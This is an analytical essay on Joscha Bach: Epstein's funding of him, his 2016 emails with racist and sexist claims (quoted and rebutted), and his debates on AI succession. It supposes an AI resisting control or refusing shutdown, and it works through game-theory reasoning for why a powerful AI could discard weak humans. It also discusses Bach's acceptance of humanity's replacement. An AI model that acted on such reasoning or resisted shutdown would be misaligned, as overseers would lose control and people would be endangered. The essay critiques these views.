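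Epstein introduced Bach to Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, in 2013. Braceras and colleagues found that the lab "hired Bach in large part because Epstein subsidized the cost". Bach declined to speak to them. The investigators held MIT's own people responsible for accepting the money. Three senior administrators knew of Epstein's record and approved the donations to the lab on condition that they stayed small and unpublicised. MIT had no policy on controversial donors for them to break, but the investigators attributed the decision to "collective and significant errors in judgment".

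Harvard reported in 2020 that it had received $9.1 million from Epstein between 1998 and 2008 and nothing after his conviction. Its investigators found that Epstein introduced Bach to the biologist Martin Nowak in 2014. Nowak then let Bach use the offices of the Program for Evolutionary Dynamics until 2019, and Bach often met Epstein there. The programme listed Bach as a research scientist, but Harvard never paid him or funded his research. The investigators could not establish whether Epstein kept paying Bach after Bach left MIT in 2016, though they noted at least two later papers in which Bach thanked Epstein for support. Bach did not respond to their requests to talk.

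In February 2026 the German broadcaster ZDF, the magazine Der Spiegel and the Austrian newspaper Der Standard reported that Epstein had paid Bach more than $1 million between 2013 and 2019, based on a joint investigation of emails, chat logs and bank statements. According to *Epstein's mind concierge* (2026), by the writer Anand Giridharadas, the arrangement began when Ito offered Bach $60,000 a year, Bach told Epstein that he needed $100,000, and Epstein agreed to cover the difference privately. Bach later sent Epstein bills for flights and rent.

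In return, Epstein got someone to try out ideas on. Bach wrote in a statement on Substack in November 2025 that Epstein was sceptical of "the consensus mechanism of peer-reviewed science" and preferred to test his own models of the world on the best minds he could find.

Epstein's money does not make Bach's theory false. Bach had developed MicroPsi and published his book before Epstein began supporting him, and who funded an argument about perception does not affect whether it is sound. But the Media Lab might not have hired Bach without the subsidy, so his job there is not good evidence of what its researchers thought of his ideas.

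### The emails and Bach's account of them

In November 2025 the US House Oversight Committee released emails between Bach and Epstein from July 2016. Epstein suggested that changing the timing of brain development might "make blacks smarter", and Bach replied "Exactly". Bach wrote that Black children in the United States have slower cognitive development, dismissed social explanations as "without any evidence" and proposed a developmental cause instead. He also claimed that women usually find abstract systems dull, and that there are "almost no women in math" because the subject neither helps people nor brings them attention.

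These claims were wrong at the time. Researchers had long linked children's test scores to poverty and lead exposure, and women were earning about 40% of American bachelor's degrees in mathematics.

In the same exchange Epstein raised mass executions of the elderly and infirm. Bach answered that treating society as an organism is fascism. He called it "probably the most efficient and rationally stringent way of governance", but said it made him "very uncomfortable" and mentioned five visits to the former concentration camp at Buchenwald. When Epstein suggested that climate change might be a good way to deal with overpopulation, Bach replied that making it expensive to raise children was "a more humane way".

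Nafeez Ahmed, writing in Byline Times (2025), argues that ideas about racial hierarchy, genetic "optimisation" and population culling circulated in the elite networks behind Silicon Valley, and that they appear "most starkly" in Epstein's emails with Bach. The remarks about race support part of this argument. On climate, though, Epstein welcomed the prospect of deaths, while Bach offered an alternative, even if he accepted that there were too many people. An exchange between two men is also weak evidence of what other people in Silicon Valley believed.

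Liquid AI, an AI company, stopped working with Bach after the emails became public. In his November statement, he wrote that ethnicity does not cause cognitive differences and called the idea scientifically untenable. He described his remarks as part of a private discussion about neuroplasticity, the brain's capacity to change.

Bach's theory of consciousness does not depend on what he wrote about race, women or fascism, so quoting the emails cannot refute it. But the emails do give a reason for caution when he speaks confidently about subjects outside his research. In one of them, he dismissed a whole body of evidence in a sentence, to a patron who was unlikely to correct him.

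A separate dispute concerns what Bach knew about Epstein. There is no evidence that Bach took part in Epstein's crimes. In his statement he wrote that people whose judgement he trusted had assured him Epstein had reformed. He also wrote that none of the academics he met through Epstein knew of any crime after the conviction. He told the newspaper Die Zeit in February 2026 that Epstein's earlier crimes were "unforgivable and inexcusable". He said he had never seen any sign of illegal or legally questionable behaviour, and would have broken off contact if he had.

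Giridharadas presents this alongside a long email from July 2017 in which Bach, at Epstein's invitation, described how others saw Epstein. Bach noted that the first sentence of Epstein's Wikipedia entry called him a sex offender. He wrote that people who got to know Epstein either compartmentalized the subject or found it "interestingly dark and edgy". He also wrote that Epstein's relationships with young women seemed "dominant-submissive", and that Epstein could not regain acceptance while he presented himself as "an unrepentant and unevolving connoisseur of immature girls".

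The email is hard to reconcile with the impression that Epstein's friends considered him reformed. Bach thought that Epstein still looked unrepentant nine years after his conviction, and in the same email he thanked Epstein for his "unwavering support". The email does not prove that Bach's later account is false, because Bach was mostly describing Epstein's reputation and did not mention any crime committed after 2008.

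Giridharadas also quotes a message Bach wrote in February 2019, a few months after the Miami Herald published detailed articles about Epstein's 2008 plea deal. Bach hoped "the current turmoils" were not worrying Epstein, then discussed his own finances. Bach invited Giridharadas to send him questions, while remarking that he was not generally interested in "partisan culture war topics". Giridharadas asked whether Bach too had compartmentalised what he knew, and what he would advise a young researcher in the same position to do. Bach had not answered when Giridharadas published his article.

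## Safety researchers against his view of AI succession

Bach has been more willing to answer people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. In June 2023 he debated Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST). Michaël Trazzi found the debate too short, so later that year he questioned Bach for about three hours on his own podcast, The Inside View.

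Few other safety researchers have criticized Bach's view of AI succession by name. Daniel Faggella, a podcaster who wants people to build a "worthy successor", is a more obvious target for opponents of "successionism", the belief that AI should replace humanity. Bach discussed the idea with him in October 2024 on the podcast The Trajectory, in the episode *Joscha Bach*.

### What Bach predicts, accepts and welcomes

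According to MLST's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy on AI risk* (2023), Bach argued that general intelligence emerges from civilizations, because individuals cannot get far alone. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, might spread into every part of the world, including human minds and bodies. In his view, people could live alongside AGI if the two developed a shared purpose. He considered global control of AI unrealistic and was unsure which future was most likely.

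Bach said in The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI* that somebody would almost certainly build AGI, though it could happen any day or take 80 years. He thought it possible but "not super likely" that AGI would deliberately wipe out humanity.

Bach is calm about AI partly because he expects humanity to do badly without it. He compares people to locusts. Once enough locusts start to swarm, the rest also have to breed and eat as fast as they can, even though all end up with less food. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*, from August 2023, he doubted that humans would be around in a million years and suspected that if humanity continues, "it'll be due to AI". In the Manifold interview, published in January 2025, he still put the chance of doom lower with AI than without it.

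Bach accepts that smarter systems will take over many decisions from humans, and he thinks they will make better ones. Explaining this view to Trazzi, he called himself a "longtermist doomer who thinks AGI is good". Even in the best case, he said, humanity would gradually evolve into something too alien for people today to care about.

Bach hopes for "mind children" that are more conscious than people and can change themselves so that they no longer suffer. When Trazzi asked whether he cared about them more than his actual children, Bach said he cared about all his children. He would not welcome just any powerful AI. He calls present systems golems, after the clay servants of Jewish legend, because they follow whatever script people give them and might be hard to stop if the script is wrong.

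### The arguments with Leahy and Trazzi

In the debate, Leahy argued that AI will probably turn out badly by default, but that people have more control over the outcome than this suggests. Bach objected that nobody can formally specify "human values", because individuals determine their own. Leahy replied that it would help to find values most people endorse, even if they disagree about others. Such partial agreement seems enough for the question of extinction, since most people do not want AI to kill them, even if they agree on little else.

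Trazzi later read Bach a passage from the debate in which Leahy agreed that it would be good for everyone to have an AGI that shared their values, but said that this "doesn't happen by magic". Somebody has to work out how to do it, Leahy said, and otherwise "you die, Joscha". Two days after the debate, on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), Leahy discussed a proposal of this kind, CoEm (cognitive emulation), which aims at AI that reasons in ways people can follow.

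Bach told Trazzi that he expected to die within about 30 years anyway. That misses Leahy's point, which was about everyone dying, including people with most of their lives ahead of them. But Bach agreed that good AGI would take work. He thought too few people were studying how AI could come to share purposes with humans, and called this the most important safety research in the world.

They also disagreed about where morality comes from. Bach took Leahy to be arguing only from a preference that he and his mother should not die. Bach said that preferences can change, and that a parent who hates the dentist still takes the children because parents have to think about the future. Trazzi answered that Leahy was using his mother to test moral theories, and would look for a better theory if one required him to sacrifice her.

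Trazzi then asked Bach whether he would let someone kill his dog for $10 if his whole family forgot the dog had existed. Bach said no and gave no reason. He probably didn't need one, because people can be more confident about a case like this than about any theory of what the distant future requires, and this supports Leahy's method.

### Whether a more capable AI would keep humans

Bach's main reason for expecting cooperation comes from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they play repeatedly, a player who betrays the other can lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. Bach told Trazzi that in an infinite game "you should basically never defect". He wants AI to align itself with whatever agent plays the longest game. He calls this agent God, after Thomas Aquinas's idea of the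 best possible agent, and means an agent that emerges when others coordinate. In 2026 he was still describing God to Rutt as an optimum of collective agency.

Repeated interaction protects humans only if they can leave the AI worse off for betraying them. Suppose that each round of cooperation is worth 3 points to an AI, that betrayal wins it 5 points once, that each round of the conflict afterwards is worth 1, and that the AI values each round δ times as much as the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), and betrayal is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is worth more if δ is more than 1/2, so an AI that is patient enough would keep cooperating.

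But if humans are too weak to fight back, each round after the betrayal might be worth 4 points to the AI instead of 1. Cooperation would then be the better choice only if δ were more than 2, which is impossible. So however patient an AI is, it has no reason of this kind to keep people who can neither help nor hurt it.

Bach also told The Inside View that if people could free themselves of their limitations and draw on all possible knowledge, they would end up with nearly the same perspective, whoever they had been before. He thinks an AI like that might love humans and "decide to keep us around". Many safety researchers instead accept the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

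One of Bach's examples counts against him. He described Genghis Khan as hugely successful and said that people today all descend from groups that displaced others. He added that a barbarian's values would not work for long now. Those values would fail largely because other people would stop the barbarian, but people might not be able to stop a sufficiently powerful AI.

Bach worries that AIs might go to war with each other and with people before they are wise enough to cooperate, and that the planet might be "formatted" as a result. He has given different accounts of what would keep AI in check. In 2023 he told Fridman that advanced AIs would probably merge into one. On Manifold he said that people could use more AI to solve the problems that malicious users or rogue AI create. Both could be true at different times, but after a merger no other AI would be left to defend anyone.

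### Accepting replacement for other people

Bach regards personal identity as a fiction and says that people who give it up lose their fear of death. He also points out that everyone dies already. Trazzi objected that this is no reason to stop caring whether all humans die. Bach denied making that argument and said he meant that people are conscious minds that happen to run on human brains, and that consciousness could continue on something else.

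This may console someone about their own death, but it does not entitle them to accept death on other people's behalf. In his own life, Bach respects others' choices. He is a vegetarian but would not punish his children for eating meat, and he calls himself a classical liberal who thinks people should be free to decide whom they align themselves with. When Fridman asked whether he would press a button that uploaded him and ended his present identity, he said he would, apart from his responsibilities to his family and friends. Billions of other people have similar responsibilities, and nobody has asked them whether they would press it.

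Bach can reply that people who prevent AI also decide for others, including the minds that would otherwise have existed. Trazzi asked Bach whether he would let his wife and children die so that a thousand AGIs could live. Bach did not answer directly, but asked Trazzi to imagine bacteria debating whether to delay photosynthesis, which displaced much of the older life on Earth but made animals possible. He gave Fridman a version of this analogy with worried fungi and said that, from this perspective, preventing AI looks like "a very big sin".

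Bach's analogy describes the change from the perspective of those who benefited. The bacteria had no wishes to override. Bach himself notes that some older forms of life survived around undersea vents, so his example fits coexistence better than replacement. Trazzi said that a bacterium with a 10% chance of becoming something better and a 90% chance of killing everyone would not press the button. Bach moved on to *The Lord of the Rings* without saying what odds he would accept.

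In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit tries to explain why ideas like this spread. He argues that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, and that such an ideology relieves the pain by making humanity's replacement seem desirable, heroic or inevitable. Bach's remarks about losing the fear of death fit this description. Bach explains his opponents in a similar way, telling Trazzi that making people worry is a way to control them, as in a cult, but neither explanation shows whether the fear is justified.

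### Whether anyone can slow AI down

Bach asked Trazzi whether anything had ever improved because people delayed it. He argued that cars became safe because people built them and then dealt with the problems that appeared. Trazzi mentioned the Cuban missile crisis, and Bach replied that nobody had planned a nuclear war that others then postponed.

A better counterexample is thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up its approval from 1960 because she wanted more evidence of safety. Doctors elsewhere then linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. The United States largely avoided this harm because the delay let Americans learn from other countries' mistake. Looking for problems in advance matters even more if the first serious mistake with AI might kill everyone.

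Bach's practical objections to a slowdown are stronger. In 2023 he thought existing language models might already be good enough to be parts of an AGI, so a ban would have to undo some progress and perhaps outlaw large chips. Researchers might then switch to methods that need less computing power, which could be more dangerous. He also argued that AI is so useful that companies and countries outside any agreement would keep building it. He observed that the nuclear powers stopped others from getting the bomb but kept their own, and that Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons for promises that did not protect it.

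On the podcast Technology and Security, Leahy cited the moratorium on human cloning as a sign that international governance can work. Cloning is a weak precedent because few governments or companies stood to gain much from it. Nuclear weapons are a better precedent. Only nine countries have them, although many more could build them, so international pressure can limit a useful and dangerous technology without abolishing it. Bach doubts that this would work for AI, which he thinks people could build in their basements.

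Bach does not reject all regulation. He told Trazzi that every new law should come with a measurable goal and lapse if it fails to reach it. He complained that the most visible result of Europe's data protection law was the cookie banner. He also supported safety protocols for AI like those in biotechnology, and suggested restricting general-purpose language models to adults.

But Bach also said that AI research was "still too slow". He feared that another slump in AI would make humanity miss its last chance to build AGI, because technological civilization might not survive many more decades. If the chance of losing the ability to build AGI were 1% a year, a ten-year delay would carry a risk of just under 10%. If Bach considered that loss as bad as an AI catastrophe, the delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the chance of a catastrophe by more than 10 percentage points. Bach told Trazzi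 that he could not put numbers on the risk of collapse, so he has not shown that a delay would be a mistake.

Some powerful people now want the coordination that Bach considered unrealistic. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Next Web reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. These are proposals, and no working system of global control exists, so he could still be right.

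### A successor that feels nothing

Bach said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he considers only conscious agents to be moral agents and that people should make conscious AI their primary goal. He expected AI to disrupt the world unpredictably and wanted at least some of what came afterwards to be "interesting and conscious". But he has also said that advanced AI may have no use for awareness, which would leave a "very boring" universe. On Manifold, he said he suspected that the vivid sense of being in a real world fades as a mind advances, and that self-improving AI might pass through such a stage much faster than people do.

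If AI successors had no conscious experience, his case for succession would fail by his own standard. They might prove theorems and travel between the stars, but they would enjoy none of it, and no conscious beings would remain. Anyone who thinks that only living things can be conscious should expect this of every computer that might replace us. Experts don't agree enough about AI consciousness to rule this out. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, calls it dubious to say either that AI is obviously not conscious or that it probably already is.

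CIMC could help by finding out what consciousness does and how to build it. According to Lifeboat Foundation, Bach argued in his 2025 talk that self-organizing agents require consciousness. If he is right, advanced AI will probably be conscious unless its designers make it coherent in some other way. But CIMC's experiments would not settle whether a machine feels anything. Other companies could also build an unconscious AI that was cheaper or more powerful, and CIMC could not stop them.

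### The risks of building conscious machines

Bach told Fridman that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger strongly opposes creating superhuman intelligence because it could lead to superhuman suffering. Bach disagrees. In his view, pain is a signal that one part of the mind sends another to make it perform better. If the sender lacks the information needed to improve the performance, it may keep increasing the pain without solving the problem, which results in suffering. Bach doubts that an advanced AI would suffer for long, because it could find the source of the signal and change it.

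He admitted that what seems a short time to us might be long for a fast machine. If an AI thought a million times faster than a person, one minute of distress would last almost two years from its point of view.

A bigger problem is that Bach wants researchers to start with a small, controllable AI, perhaps one like a cat. Such an AI could not redesign its own mind, so it could not escape suffering in the way he describes. Letting it rewrite itself would solve that problem but make it harder to control. Bach also said on Manifold that a mind needs wisdom before it can safely regulate its own pain as it likes, and an early experimental AI would probably lack that wisdom.

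*Why and How Not to Build a Conscious Robot* (The Good Determinist, 2026) draws on Metzinger to argue that consciousness is not good in itself, because its value depends on what someone experiences. It recommends not giving AI the abilities that seem to make animals conscious. Seth doubts that computation can produce consciousness, but he thinks creating conscious AI, or even AI that only seems conscious, would be a bad idea. If Bach is right that an unconscious successor would be a disaster, avoiding conscious AI is safe only if people also avoid building a successor.

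TechSpot reported in December 2026 that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called protecting the welfare of AI models "very dangerous". He argued that telling models during training that their welfare matters would make them very hard to control. Suleyman denies that AIs are conscious, so he is not objecting to CIMC's project directly. But a machine that had its own interests might resist control even if nobody had trained it to care about them.

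Bach wants AI to work out for itself what is right rather than obey. He told Trazzi that people who behave well only to avoid punishment lack moral agency. An AI that could question its instructions might refuse to help a dictator, but it might also refuse to let its makers switch it off.
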